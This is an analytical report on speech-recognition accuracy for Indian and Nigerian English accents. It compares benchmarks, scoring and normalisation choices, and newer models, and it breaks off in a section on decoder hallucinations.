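Whisper-large made 4.5 times as many errors on Svarah, a benchmark of Indian English speech, as on native speakers. LibriSpeech scores were a poor guide to performance on Indian speech. Data2Vec and wav2vec 2.0 did better than Whisper-large on LibriSpeech's audiobooks but made more than three times as many errors as it did on Svarah.

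Javed and colleagues attribute the ranking to the variety of the training speech. OpenAI collected Whisper's recordings from the web, so they are varied but some of their transcripts are faulty. Nvidia combined 11 sources of carefully transcribed speech. Meta's and Microsoft's models (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM) learned to transcribe only from LibriSpeech. Model size does not explain the ranking, since Whisper-base, with 74 million parameters, did better than the Conformer, with 120 million, and wav2vec 2.0, with 317 million.

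The explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in ways other than variety. Whisper was trained on about 18 times as much transcribed English as the Conformer and over 400 times as much as wav2vec 2.0. Its decoder can also use context to correct misrecognised sounds, which the Conformer and the LibriSpeech-trained models cannot do because they are CTC models. The team tested all of them without a separate language model to measure how well each one handled the sounds.

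Their experiment cannot support their further conclusion that pretraining on varied untranscribed speech helps less than training on varied transcribed speech. The untranscribed speech was not very varied, since it was 60,000 hours of LibriVox audiobooks, the same source as LibriSpeech. Pretraining on more varied YouTube audio clearly helped the recogniser that Aksënova and colleagues tested.

### The strange scores of the commercial services

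Javed and colleagues also conclude that open models outperform commercial ones on Indian English, but the figures for Google and Azure are too odd to support that conclusion. When native speakers read a short paragraph aloud, Azure's US setting got 24.2% of the words wrong and Google's Indian setting got 63.7% wrong. Most of the open models scored between 1% and 3% on the same recordings. A commercial service that did this badly on clear native speech would not have found customers, so the most likely cause is a fault in how the test called the services. For instance, if the software returned only the words up to the first long pause, the rest of the paragraph would count as deletions.

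The printed error rates for read sentences and unscripted answers are probably swapped for both Azure and Google. As printed, Azure's error rate was 24.0% on read sentences, 10.1% on unscripted answers and 15.7% on everyday requests. Weighted by the hours of each type of speech, these average about 13%, far below Azure's overall rate of 20.9%. Swapping the first two figures raises the average to 20.5%. The same swap raises Google's average from 19.1% to 20.6%, against an overall rate of 20.7%. Azure's error rate would then be 10.1% on short read sentences and 24.0% on unscripted answers, in which people pause to think.

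Javed and colleagues make a smaller mistake about the size of the gap. They write that the open models' error rates on Svarah exceed those on native speakers by up to 43 percentage points, but the largest such gap in their results is 24.5 points, for WavLM. The 43-point difference comes from Google's Indian setting, which did far better on Svarah than on native speakers.

### Differences between first languages

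The table below gives the error rates by first language for four systems. The minutes of speech come from the repository for AI4Bharat's *Svarah*.

| First language | Minutes | Whisper-large | Nvidia Conformer | wav2vec 2.0 | Google (Indian setting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maithili | 46 | 4.5% | 11.6% | 20.7% | 15.4% |
| Hindi | 24 | 5.3% | 10.9% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Tamil | 26 | 5.3% | 10.7% | 17.8% | 17.4% |
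| Gujarati | 22 | 6.0% | 12.7% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| Odia | 37 | 6.2% | 12.1% | 24.5% | 17.5% |
| Urdu | 38 | 6.2% | 14.2% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Konkani | 32 | 6.4% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 19.2% |
| Kannada | 43 | 6.6% | 14.6% | 27.2% | 17.7% |
| Punjabi | 16 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 22.3% | 17.4% |
| Marathi | 18 | 6.8% | 15.0% | 24.6% | 18.6% |
| Kashmiri | 24 | 6.9% | 12.6% | 20.3% | 27.8% |
| Sindhi | 11 | 7.3% | 16.8% | 27.2% | 19.1% |
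| Telugu | 30 | 7.5% | 14.3% | 23.4% | 18.8% |
| Bengali | 20 | 7.6% | 14.1% | 24.1% | 18.5% |
| Dogri | 26 | 8.0% | 16.5% | 29.1% | 21.1% |
| Malayalam | 41 | 8.1% | 14.7% | 23.7% | 24.9% |
| Nepali | 70 | 9.8% | 20.5% | 34.4% | 27.5% |
| Assamese | 16 | 10.1% | 21.4% | 32.3% | 20.6% |
| Bodo | 38 | 11.6% | 18.5% | 29.9% | 26.7% |

Whisper-large made 2.6 times as many errors on Bodo speakers as on Maithili speakers. Its error rate on Maithili speakers was still higher than on the native speakers in either comparison set.

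Most of the differences in the middle of the table are too small to be meaningful. With about six speakers per language, one person with a poor microphone or an unusual hobby can move a group's error rate by several points, and the Sindhi speakers recorded only 11 minutes in total. Nepali, Assamese and Bodo stand out more clearly, with the three highest error rates for Whisper-large, the Conformer and wav2vec 2.0 alike. Javed and colleagues associate all three with India's north-east and point out that few recordings exist in these languages. A shortage of Bodo recordings would not in itself harm an English recogniser, but recordings of Bodo-accented English are presumably scarce too.

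The open models all transcribed the same clips, and a noisy clip is hard for any of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Google and Azure both had high error rates on the Nepali and Bodo speakers. On the Assamese speakers, Google's error rate was the same as its overall rate and Azure's was below its own. The evidence for a north-eastern accent gap is therefore stronger for Nepali and Bodo speakers than for Assamese speakers, who contributed only 16 minutes of audio.

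The family of a speaker's first language does not predict the error rate well. Whisper-large had the same error rate on speakers of Tamil, a Dravidian language, as on speakers of Hindi, an Indo-Aryan one, although Javed and colleagues had expected speakers from the two families to sound quite different. The error rate was clearly higher for speakers of Malayalam, a close relative of Tamil. Speakers of Assamese, another Indo-Aryan language, had nearly twice the error rate of Hindi speakers.

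The Nepali speakers in Svarah live in India. In *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Dahal and Dahal (2026) recorded 57 people in Nepal, mostly reading prepared sentences, and report error rates of 38.2% for Whisper-large and 38.3% for Nvidia's large Conformer. Svarah's rates are 9.8% and 20.5%. The gap is so large that differences in scoring, such as how each team treated punctuation and numbers, probably contribute to it.

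### Shopping lists and account numbers

Unscripted speech added little to the error rate. Whisper-large scored 6.2% on the read sentences and 7.4% on the unscripted answers. Error rates rose more between read sentences and everyday requests, from 6.2% to 11.2% for Whisper-large, from 12.6% to 23.3% for the Conformer, and from 22.8% to 34.6% for wav2vec 2.0.

The requests are full of brand names, bank names, foods and long numbers. One is to add two kilos of tomatoes and a Cadbury chocolate to a shopping cart. Another is to transfer 1,000 rupees from a numbered account at SBI (the State Bank of India) to someone's UPI ID, an address in India's instant payment system. A decoder's knowledge of likely English is little help with the numbers, because the surrounding words don't indicate which digit comes next. A single wrong digit can send the money to the wrong account or stop the payment.

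Some of the extra errors may come from formatting. The transcribers followed the conventions of Switchboard, a corpus of American telephone calls, and wrote numbers as words, while Whisper tends to write digits. Unless the scoring treated the two forms as equivalent, a correctly recognised number would count as several errors. No American or British speakers read the same requests, so the 11.2% also includes any errors that the names and numbers would cause regardless of accent.

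### Newer models

In February 2026 Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, released Saaras V3, a recogniser for English and 22 Indian languages. According to Sarvam's *Introducing Saaras V3*, the company trained it on more than a million hours of audio. Sarvam tested it on Svarah against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe, Deepgram's Nova-3 and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2. Saaras V3 had the lowest error rate of the five, as Shivam (2026) reported in *Saaras V3 beats Gemini, GPT-4o on Indian speech benchmarks, says Sarvam AI*.

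That ranking does not show whether the gap to native speech has closed, because Sarvam's written account gives the order but not the error rates, and the test did not include native speakers. The 19.3% that Sarvam quotes for Saaras V3 refers to speech in ten Indian languages, not to English. Sarvam also has a stake in the test, since Pratyush Kumar, the co-founder who presented the results, helped create Svarah. AI4Bharat made the test public in 2023, so any of the five developers could have trained on it since, knowingly or not. Sarvam's *Saaras* documentation now recommends a replacement model, V4, which adds other English accents, but it gives no Svarah score.

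*PAREDA* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, using recordings of people with Indian and Australian accents talking about research on language processing. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an error rate of 8.96% on the Indian speech and 8.62% on the Australian. Two versions of Whisper, OpenAI's own service and CrisperWhisper, did better on Indian speakers than on Australian speakers when one person was talking alone. In other recordings, OpenAI's service did better on the Australians, while CrisperWhisper did better on the Indians. CrisperWhisper also had the lowest error rate in the study, 4.08% on one set of Indian samples.

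In this material, the gap between Indian and Australian speakers almost disappears. But the topic is specialised, and people who can discuss research at length in English are probably even more fluent than the speakers in Svarah. Australian English is also an easier comparison than American English, which recognisers transcribe best.

Two newer tests should give better evidence. The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of recognisers run by the AI platform Hugging Face, has added Indian English and Hindi sets called Monsoon, which Bezzam, Banga and colleagues describe in *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*. Together the sets have 4,888 speakers from hundreds of districts, about 40 times as many as Svarah, and record each speaker's region, age and gender. The leaderboard also uses private recordings, which developers cannot train on. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer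 Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* lists about an hour of read Indian English alongside American, Canadian and Australian sets of the same kind, all supplied by Appen. Comparing a recogniser's scores on these four sets is a fairer way to compare accents than comparing its scores on Indian phone recordings and American audiobooks.

### Medical conversations

Recognisers do much worse when the speakers are not recording themselves for a test. Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *SamaVaani*, audited eight recognisers on real psychiatric interviews in Kannada, Hindi and Indian English. In the first version of the audit, from December 2025, the team reported English results for six of them:

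| Recogniser | WER on English interviews |
|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 14.2% |
| Sarvam | 34.3% |
| Gemma 3n (Google's small open model) | 40.2% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 46.8% |
| Omnilingual ASR (Meta) | 58.6% |
| Google's speech-to-text service | 74.6% |

The best and worst systems are both Google's. Whisper's error rate is more than six times the 7.2% that an earlier Whisper-large scored on Svarah, although both tests are in Indian English.

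The interviews explain much of this. In one, the doctor asks the patient to rate how important something is from zero to ten, and the patient answers "umm 10", then repeats it in two slightly different ways. Answers this short give a recogniser hardly any context. The team also mentions overlapping speech, badly placed microphones, background noise, unfinished sentences, and patients who switch between languages. They had no interviews with native English speakers for comparison, so the study does not show how much of the error rate comes from accent.

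The breakdown of errors is harder to interpret. For Sarvam's recogniser on English, the team reports 8.9% substitutions, 16.4% deletions and 36.9% insertions, and suspects that many of the inserted words are hallucinations. These add up to 62.2%, but Sarvam's overall error rate was 34.3%. The figures are medians, which need not add up to the total, but for Gemini too the sum is twice the overall rate. The team may be right about the hallucinations, but these figures are weak evidence for them.

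The team used Sarvam's transcripts, which give the time of each word, to compare groups of speakers. Across all three languages, the median error rate was 56.8% for patients and 50.5% for doctors. The difference was smaller in English, at 47.2% against 44.4%. Patients without a degree had about the same English error rate as graduates, 31.9% against 32.8%. This makes Svarah's lack of non-graduates somewhat less worrying, although patients who can hold a psychiatric interview in English are a select group whatever their schooling.

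The regional pattern in the interviews does not match Svarah's. Sarvam's English error rate was 60.8% for patients from the west, compared with 30.8% for the east, 32.6% for the south, 38.0% for the north and 38.2% for the north-east. In Svarah, Whisper-large's error rates were below average for speakers of the western languages Gujarati and Marathi. The team suggests that patients from the west use more abbreviations, but a few bad recordings could produce the same result. Kumar and colleagues have since fine-tuned two of the open models to narrow the gaps between doctors and patients and between men and women.

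Error rates are lower in a 2026 test by Eka Care, an Indian health technology company. The company tested its own recogniser and seven others on medical conversations in Indian English. The model card for Eka Care's *Parrotlet-a 2.5 Pro* reports a "semantic" WER, which ignores differences in how a system writes numbers, units and drug names. It also reports the share of medical keywords, such as drugs, doses and conditions, that each system got right.

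| Recogniser | Semantic WER | Medical keywords correct |
|---|---|---|
| Parrotlet-a 2.5 Pro (Eka Care) | 9.2% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.1% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT Transcribe (OpenAI) | 13.0% | 91.0% |
| Saaras V3 (Sarvam) | 14.6% | 87.2% |
| Scribe v2 (ElevenLabs) | 16.2% | 86.2% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 17.5% | 83.8% |
| Prisma v2.5 (Gnani) | 26.1% | 72.3% |

Eka Care's model came first in the company's own test, as Sarvam's model had in Sarvam's test. Sarvam's Saaras V3 did worse in Eka Care's test than both Gemini models and OpenAI's. Those competitors are newer versions or close relatives of the systems Saaras V3 beat on Svarah. Eka Care had trained its recogniser on medical conversations, which may resemble the test recordings. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro almost disappears on the medical keywords.

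Different versions of Gemini had error rates between 12% and 15% in the two medical tests. Whisper-large-v3 had 17.5% in one and 46.8% in the other, and more lenient scoring is unlikely to explain all of that difference. Sound quality may explain more of it. Eka Care used a program that estimates intelligibility to sort its recordings into four grades. On Indian English, the error rate of its own recogniser rose from 6.5% on the best grade to 25.1% on the worst, and that of the next-best system rose from 8.6% to 43.9%.

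## How much of the measured gap is caused by accent?

Whisper's word error rate (WER) on Nigerian English is about 25 percentage points higher than on LibriSpeech, the American audiobook test. When Nigerians and other speakers read the same sentences, or sentences from one pool, the difference is 3 to 18 points. Accent matters, but drug names, poor microphones, hesitations and transcript scoring also contribute to the 25-point gap. For Indian English, the corresponding gap is only about 5 points for Whisper-large on the Svarah test, and few studies have controlled for factors other than accent.

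### What else differs between the recordings

The Nigerian and Indian tests differ from LibriSpeech's audiobooks in many ways besides accent. In AfriSpeech-200, the pan-African collection, Whisper-large's error rate was 13.5 percentage points higher on clinical sentences than on general ones. In Svarah, the model's error rate was 5 points higher on everyday requests than on read sentences, and about one point higher on unscripted answers.

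Recording conditions are harder to separate from accent because, as Aksënova and colleagues point out, recording quality and background noise can differ systematically between regions. If people in one city mostly use cheap phones in noisy streets, a recogniser will do worse on that city's accent even if it handles the accent perfectly.

Transcription rules also add errors. Olatunji and colleagues asked their speakers to pronounce "mmHg" as "millimetres of mercury". If the reference transcript contains "130/80 mmHg", which counts as two words, a recogniser that writes exactly what it hears produces "130 over 80 millimetres of mercury". No word matches, so the output is scored as two substitutions and four insertions, a WER of 300% on a phrase the recogniser heard correctly.

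The accent labels are also unreliable. *Speaking of accent* (Prinos, Patwari and Power, 2024) quotes a definition of accents as loose bundles of features spread over geographic or social space, covering intonation and rhythm as well as vowels and consonants. Test sets reduce this to a label that speakers choose for themselves. In AfriSpeech-200, some people gave their accent as "French" or "English", and others gave two accents. Zulu speakers appear under both "Zulu" and "isiZulu", two names for the same language. Whisper's error rate was 22.3% on the "Zulu" group and 18.2% on the "isiZulu" group, and Azure's was 32.9% and 25.4%. So error rates can differ by 4 to 7.5 points between groups with the same accent, even when each has about a hundred clips.

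### Two scores for one model on one test

Olatunji and colleagues report a WER of 16.7% for Whisper-large on LibriSpeech, while Javed and colleagues, who built Svarah, report 2.7% for what appears to be the same model on the same test. Nearly all of that difference comes from formatting.

LibriSpeech's reference transcripts are in capitals, have no punctuation and spell out numbers, while Whisper outputs ordinary prose. Suppose the recogniser correctly identifies every word of the twelve-word reference "MISTER BROWN PAID TWENTY POUNDS FOR THE HORSE AND RODE IT HOME".

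| Processing before scoring | Recogniser's text | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mr. Brown paid £20 for the horse, and rode it home. | 12 | 100% |
| Ignore capitals | mr. brown paid £20 for the horse, and rode it home. | 5 | 41.7% |
| Also remove punctuation and symbols | mr brown paid 20 for the horse and rode it home | 3 | 25.0% |
| Also spell out abbreviations and amounts | mister brown paid twenty pounds for the horse and rode it home | 0 | 0% |

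These steps are called text normalisation, and the scoring program must apply them to both the reference and the recogniser's text before it counts errors. Many normalisers also treat British and American spellings as the same word. Too much normalisation hides real mistakes. For example, the normaliser OpenAI released with Whisper deletes vowel signs from Indian scripts such as Malayalam, so a wrong vowel no longer counts as an error.

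Neither team describes how it normalised its transcripts, but the scores give a good indication. Javed and colleagues' 2.7% on LibriSpeech matches the rate that OpenAI published for Whisper after normalisation. Olatunji and colleagues kept digits and some punctuation because doctors need them. On LibriSpeech they measured 16.7% for Whisper-large, 16.6% for the medium model and 16.7% for the small one, which has about a sixth as many parameters as the large. On African speech the small model was worse, at 39.1% against 30.6%. If misheard words made up most of the 16.7%, the small model would have had a higher rate on LibriSpeech too, as in Javed and colleagues' results, where the rate rises from 2.7% to 3.1% and 4.2% as the models get smaller.

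But formatting cannot be the whole explanation. Nvidia's CTC Conformer writes neither capitals nor punctuation, yet it scored 2.1% in Javed and colleagues' test and 21.0% in Olatunji and colleagues'. Something else, perhaps a mismatch between audio and transcripts or a fault in the software, must have inflated the higher score.

The apparent size of the accent gap depends heavily on which LibriSpeech figure is used. Whisper-large's 30.6% error rate on African speech is less than twice 16.7% but more than eleven times 2.7%. The comparison with 16.7% uses one team's scoring for both figures, but it implies something implausible. Whisper's error rate was 14.2% on Afrikaans speakers, many of whose sentences were medical, so it would seem to transcribe them better than it transcribes Americans reading novels.

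This is probably because the AfriSpeech reference transcripts contain punctuation and digits, as Whisper's output does, while the LibriSpeech transcripts contain neither. The same scoring rule therefore penalises Whisper more on LibriSpeech, so subtracting 14 points from the African rates would not correct them. When Ashungafac and colleagues later scored AfriSpeech-200 with a full normaliser, the newer Whisper-large-v3 still had an error rate of 26.5%.

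Most of the 30.6% was real, but the 16.7% was mostly an artefact. A fair comparison needs the same normaliser on both test sets and references written in a similar style.

### 2,713 people reading one paragraph

Having everyone read the same text, as in the Speech Accent Archive, removes differences in subject matter. Linguists wrote the archive's 69-word paragraph, which begins "Please call Stella", to include most of the sounds of English. Eleven of its words, including "thick" and "three", contain a "th", which many Indian and Nigerian speakers pronounce as a stop.

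In *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition*, DiChristofano, Shuster and colleagues (2022) ran 2,713 of these recordings through the speech services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in 2021. The speakers came from 171 birth countries and had 212 first languages. Each sat in a quiet room, 8 to 10 inches from the microphone, and could ask about unfamiliar words before reading the paragraph once. The team published its normalisation rules, which include ignoring capitals, removing punctuation at the edges of words and turning digits into words.

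Instead of WER they used word information lost (WIL), which runs from 0 for a perfect transcript to 1 for a useless one. With H for the number of correct words, and S, D and I as in the formula for WER, it is

$$\text{WIL}=1-\frac{H^2}{(H+S+D)(H+S+I)}$$

In the example from the start of this report, the recogniser got five words right and turned "Ogochukwu" into "go chuck", which counts as one substitution and one insertion. This gives a WER of 33.3% but a WIL of 1 − 25/(6 × 7), or about 0.40. The audit's scores therefore cannot be compared directly with the error rates in the other tests.

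All three services did better on people whose first language was English, with a difference in WIL of 0.17 for Google, 0.14 for Amazon and 0.11 for Microsoft. Among the ten most common first languages, speakers of English, Dutch and German had the best scores, and speakers of Mandarin, Spanish and Russian had the worst. The published analysis has no separate score for people born in Nigeria or India. It groups speakers by first language and uses birth country only to mark who was born in the United States or another NATO member state.

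In 2021, Google offered settings for 16 national varieties, including Nigerian and Indian English. The team ran every recording through all of them and kept the best transcript for each speaker. A real user could not do this, because it requires knowing the correct text. The gap between first-language and second-language speakers shrank only from 0.17 to 0.14. Even when the team gave this advantage to second-language speakers alone and used the US setting for everyone else, a gap of 0.10 remained.

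The team then fitted a regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The factors included age, sex, the age at which people began speaking English, whether they learned it in class, and time spent in English-speaking countries. People who began speaking English later scored worse on every service, while those with a Germanic first language scored better.

Being born in a NATO country other than the United States was also associated with better scores. It lowers a predicted WIL of 0.25 to between 0.19 and 0.21, depending on the service, which is about the same effect as starting English six to ten years earlier. DiChristofano and colleagues interpret this as evidence that recognisers favour countries aligned with American power. But most NATO members are European, and membership may reflect other factors, such as how much speech from a country was in the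 companies' training data, or how closely its languages resemble English beyond the Germanic family. The audit did not measure either.

Another of its results fits the training-data explanation better. On Google's service, speaking English as a first language gave no additional advantage once the regression accounted for birthplace, age of learning and time abroad. Birth in the United States lowered a predicted WIL of 0.25 to about 0.11. The advantage apparently came from sounding American, as one would expect from a recogniser trained mostly on American speech.

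*Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tests whether error rates on second-language English follow the structural distance between English and the speaker's first language. The data include 15.5 hours of the Speech Accent Archive. In all the recognisers tested, the internal representations of second-language speech stayed clearly separate from those of first-language speech, which suggests that the encoders had not learned to disregard accent.

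The fixed paragraph does not remove every difference between speakers. DiChristofano and colleagues compared each transcript with the printed paragraph, not with what the person said, so a reader who stumbled or skipped a word made the recogniser look worse. Second-language readers probably did this more often, which would widen the measured gap. Three quarters of the speakers had lived in the United States, and their accents are probably milder than those of people who have always lived in Lagos or Delhi, which would narrow the gap. The regression's factors together explain only a quarter to a third of the variation between speakers.

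The services of 2021 are out of date, but newer work with fixed texts also finds large gaps. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In several sets, everyone read the same material, such as sentences from *The Little Prince* or the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The study normalised all transcripts in the same way and, for each set, compared American or southern British speakers with speakers of the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points, between southern British and Irish speakers, to 26 points, between American and Vietnamese speakers reading *The Little Prince*.

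Metzger and colleagues chose the worst accent in each set, so these figures show how large an accent gap can be, not how large it usually is. The averages also include some weak recognisers from 2021. None of the worst groups was Nigerian or Indian. The closest were speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, who had the highest error rates on two sets of short, simple sentences.

*Leveraging native language information for improved accented speech recognition* (2019) trained a small recogniser on American and Australian speech and tested it on recordings made under the same conditions. The recogniser got 15.2% of characters wrong for American speakers, 18.4% for Hispanic speakers and 31.9% for Indian speakers. Differences in microphones or background noise cannot explain why the error rate for Indian speakers was about double that for American speakers. However, the training data included no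 Indian English, whereas modern recognisers have almost certainly been trained on some, so the result is a poor guide to the size of the gap today.

### British and Nigerian readings of the same sentences

The best recent comparison of real recordings for Nigerian English comes from a speech translation study, *NaijaS2ST* (Maltais, Jeon and colleagues, 2026). It collected recordings of 40 Nigerians reading English sentences, about half of them from Kano in the north and half from around Lagos. Four southern British speakers also recorded the test sentences, and several systems translated both versions into Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba.

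They did not publish word error rates for the English. They scored the translations with SSA-COMET, an automatic measure of how well a translation preserves meaning, and higher scores are better. The table shows two of the systems. One uses Meta's Omnilingual ASR to transcribe the English and a separate program, NLLB, to translate the transcript. The other, Google's Gemini 3.1, was given a few examples and translates directly from the audio.

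| System | English speakers | Hausa | Igbo | Pidgin | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual ASR, then NLLB | British | 52.6 | 58.4 | not supported | 63.2 |
| Omnilingual ASR, then NLLB | Nigerian | 47.6 | 52.6 | not supported | 58.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 | British | 68.9 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 | Nigerian | 68.3 | 67.4 | 62.8 | 72.3 |

The two-step system scored 5 to 6 points lower on Nigerian speech in all three languages. NLLB takes only text as input, so the drop must come from worse transcripts. Gemini did about equally well on both accents, except that its Yoruba translations scored 9 points higher when the English speaker was Nigerian.

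Maltais and colleagues suggest that translation into Yoruba may benefit when the speaker's accent matches the target language. That is hard to believe, because half of the Nigerian readers came from the Hausa-speaking north and Gemini's Hausa translations did not improve. Gemini scored the same for both accents in Hausa and Igbo, which suggests that it understood the English well in either accent. The Yoruba difference more likely arose when Gemini wrote the translation, or from a fault in one of the runs. A third system, which paired Omnilingual ASR with the translation model Tiny Aya, seems to show a much larger British advantage, but its Yoruba score for Nigerian speech is 26.3 in the paper's table and 48.4 in its text, so its results can't be relied on.

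The two sets of recordings differ in more than accent. The British speakers used laptops with good microphones, while the Nigerian speakers recorded themselves through the messaging app Telegram, but the team checked the Nigerian test recordings and replaced the noisy ones. There were only four British speakers, so one unusually clear voice could move the result by a point or two.

Another experiment by the same team avoids both problems by keeping the words and sound quality the same. A speech synthesiser read Gemini's English translations in a Nigerian and a British voice, and Omnilingual ASR transcribed both. The British versions scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher across the four source languages, so the remaining accent effect was small.

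### What would a human listener get wrong?

Any listener would make some of the errors in these tests. If two people talk at once next to a generator, even a person from the same town may miss words. To control for this, people can transcribe the recordings without seeing the reference and be scored the same way as the recogniser. If the listeners' WER is 10% and the recogniser's is 30%, at most 20 points are due to the recogniser.

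Neither AfriSpeech-200 nor Svarah has a published human error rate. Javed and colleagues mention claims that recognisers have reached human parity, but these rest on error rates of about 5% that Google and Microsoft reported from tests with native speakers only. A useful baseline for Nigerian English would need both Nigerian and foreign listeners. The difference between the two groups' error rates would show how much the accent hinders unfamiliar listeners, and the Nigerians' own error rate would show how much of the speech is unclear even to people who know the accent.

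The human error rate on AfriSpeech-200 would probably be well above zero even for Nigerian listeners, because many of the sentences include rare names, and a listener who has never seen a name can only guess its spelling. Listening to the clips would also help explain some odd results. Whisper's 83% error rate on Bini comes from 76 clips that last about 15 minutes in total, so playing them would quickly show whether the recordings are at fault.

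O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen (2023), in *Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation*, compared a recogniser with human annotators on second-language English, looking at individual sounds rather than word error rates. They found that the recogniser's mistakes were systematic and consistent across speakers of similar varieties. This is evidence that accent is a cause, since noise and poor microphones would be unlikely to produce the same confusions in one speaker after another.

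### Gaps and ratios

Researchers can express an accent gap by subtracting one error rate from the other or by dividing one by the other, and even with perfect data the two methods can rank recognisers in opposite orders. These figures are from Javed and colleagues' test, with native speakers from the Speech Accent Archive as the comparison.

| Recogniser | Native speakers | Indian speakers (Svarah) | Gap | Ratio |
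|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 9.2% | 33.7% | 24.5 points | 3.7 |
| Nvidia Conformer | 1.1% | 14.6% | 13.5 points | 13.3 |
| Whisper-large | 1.6% | 7.2% | 5.6 points | 4.5 |

WavLM makes more than twice as many errors on Indian speakers as the Conformer does, so the Conformer is the better choice of the two for an Indian customer. WavLM has the lowest ratio of Indian to native-speaker errors and the Conformer has the highest, but WavLM's ratio is low because it does poorly on native speakers.

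Ratios are also very sensitive to errors unrelated to accent. If careless scoring adds 10 points to both of Whisper-large's error rates, they become 11.6% and 17.2%. The gap is still 5.6 points, but the ratio falls from 4.5 to 1.5. In the same way, the 16.7% error rate on LibriSpeech makes African speech look only twice as hard to recognize as American speech.

The gap can also mislead. A recogniser that fails on everyone has no gap, and halving all error rates halves the gap, even though speakers with the accent still get the same multiple of other people's errors. The gap is the better measure of the extra corrections a user has to make, while the ratio of the two error rates is the better measure of whether progress has favoured one group. Researchers should always publish both error rates so that readers can calculate the gap and the ratio.

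### What is left for accent

The lowest estimates for Nigerian English come from synthetic voices. In Bao's test, Whisper-large-v3's WER was 2.7 to 5.1 points higher for a Nigerian voice than for an American voice reading the same questions. Synthetic accents may be milder than those of most real speakers, so about 3 points is probably close to the minimum effect of accent.

AfriSpeech-200 gives the highest estimate. Whisper's error rate there was 32.7% on Yoruba speakers and 14.2% on Afrikaans speakers, whose sentences came from the same pool. Afrikaans is closely related to English, so its speakers' accents may cause Whisper little trouble. If so, difficult sentences and strict scoring account for roughly 14.2% of words, and accent could explain at most the remaining 18.5 points of the Yoruba error rate. Some of that gap must come from microphones, background noise and chance, since there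 were only 49 Afrikaans clips. Comparing Yoruba speakers with Swahili speakers instead lowers the maximum to 13.5 points.

For Indian English, the 5.6-point gap between Svarah and the native speakers' paragraph is a reasonable upper limit on the effect of accent for Whisper-large with fluent speakers, because Svarah's material is also harder. Microsoft's Phi-4 did almost equally well on Indian and Australian speakers discussing the same kind of topic. These tests leave out less fluent speakers, so we can infer little about them from either result.

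These ranges are wide partly because the number of errors an accent causes depends on the recording conditions and on what is said. Noise and unfamiliar names leave the decoder with less context for correcting a misheard sound, so the same pronunciation causes more errors. Accent might add 3 points to a Nigerian speaker's error rate when they read a simple question in a quiet room, and far more when they dictate a patient's name in a busy clinic. Aksënova and colleagues describe a testing method based on this effect. It distorts recordings slightly, for example by adding noise, and checks how much the transcripts change. Accents whose transcripts change most are likely to have the highest error rates.

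Tests in which everyone reads the same text also leave out differences in vocabulary and grammar. No one in the Speech Accent Archive says "okada" or "next tomorrow", so these estimates don't include any errors on Nigerian words and grammar.

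## Do larger and newer models close the gap without adaptation?

For Indian English, newer models have closed most of the gap, at least on clean recordings of people reading single sentences. On these recordings, the best recent recognisers have a word error rate (WER) one or two percentage points higher for Indian speakers than for Americans, compared with a six-point gap for a small Whisper model from 2022. For African accents, the newer designs show no clear gain over Whisper-large-v3. Larger models are not reliably more accurate. In one study, the largest Whisper model did worse on Indian speech than the smallest because it added hundreds of words that nobody had said.

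### Nine recognisers of three designs

That study, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), compared nine open models without fine-tuning. One is wav2vec 2.0, a CTC model, and three are sizes of Whisper. The other five use a pretrained large language model as the decoder: two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, Nvidia's Canary-Qwen and two sizes of IBM's Granite-Speech.

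The test had roughly 43,000 recordings, but few of them can be used to compare accents. About 26,500 come from Fair-Speech, a Meta collection in which people in the United States read the same set of sentences. The rest come from Common Voice, where volunteers read single sentences, and only 2,333 of those clips belong to the six accent groups that the team compared. The team measured fairness by dividing the worst group's WER by the best group's, so 1 would mean equal error rates.

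| Recogniser | Indian (511 clips) | African (51) | US (1,193) | Words added to Indian speech | Worst ÷ best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 25.2% | 23.3% | 16.4% | 1.79% | 2.13 |
| Whisper-small | 17.6% | 20.3% | 11.5% | 3.22% | 3.23 |
| Whisper-medium | 13.2% | 11.5% | 8.8% | 1.53% | 3.15 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 19.0% | 13.0% | 7.5% | 9.62% | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.1% | 9.6% | 7.5% | 1.05% | 2.72 |
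| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 7.8% | 8.0% | 5.8% | 0.68% | 1.82 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 5.8% | 0.72% | 2.00 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 10.4% | 10.0% | 8.3% | 0.82% | 3.30 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.9% | 16.1% | 10.6% | 3.07% | 3.74 |

The larger Qwen3-ASR did better than the smaller one on both Indian and African speech. The larger Granite did worse on both, although the two Granite models share an encoder. Whisper improved from small to medium but got worse beyond medium.

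### Words that nobody said

When the pronunciation is unfamiliar or the sound is unclear, the encoder's output doesn't strongly favour any word, so Whisper's decoder relies mostly on the text it has already written. This can cause two kinds of error.

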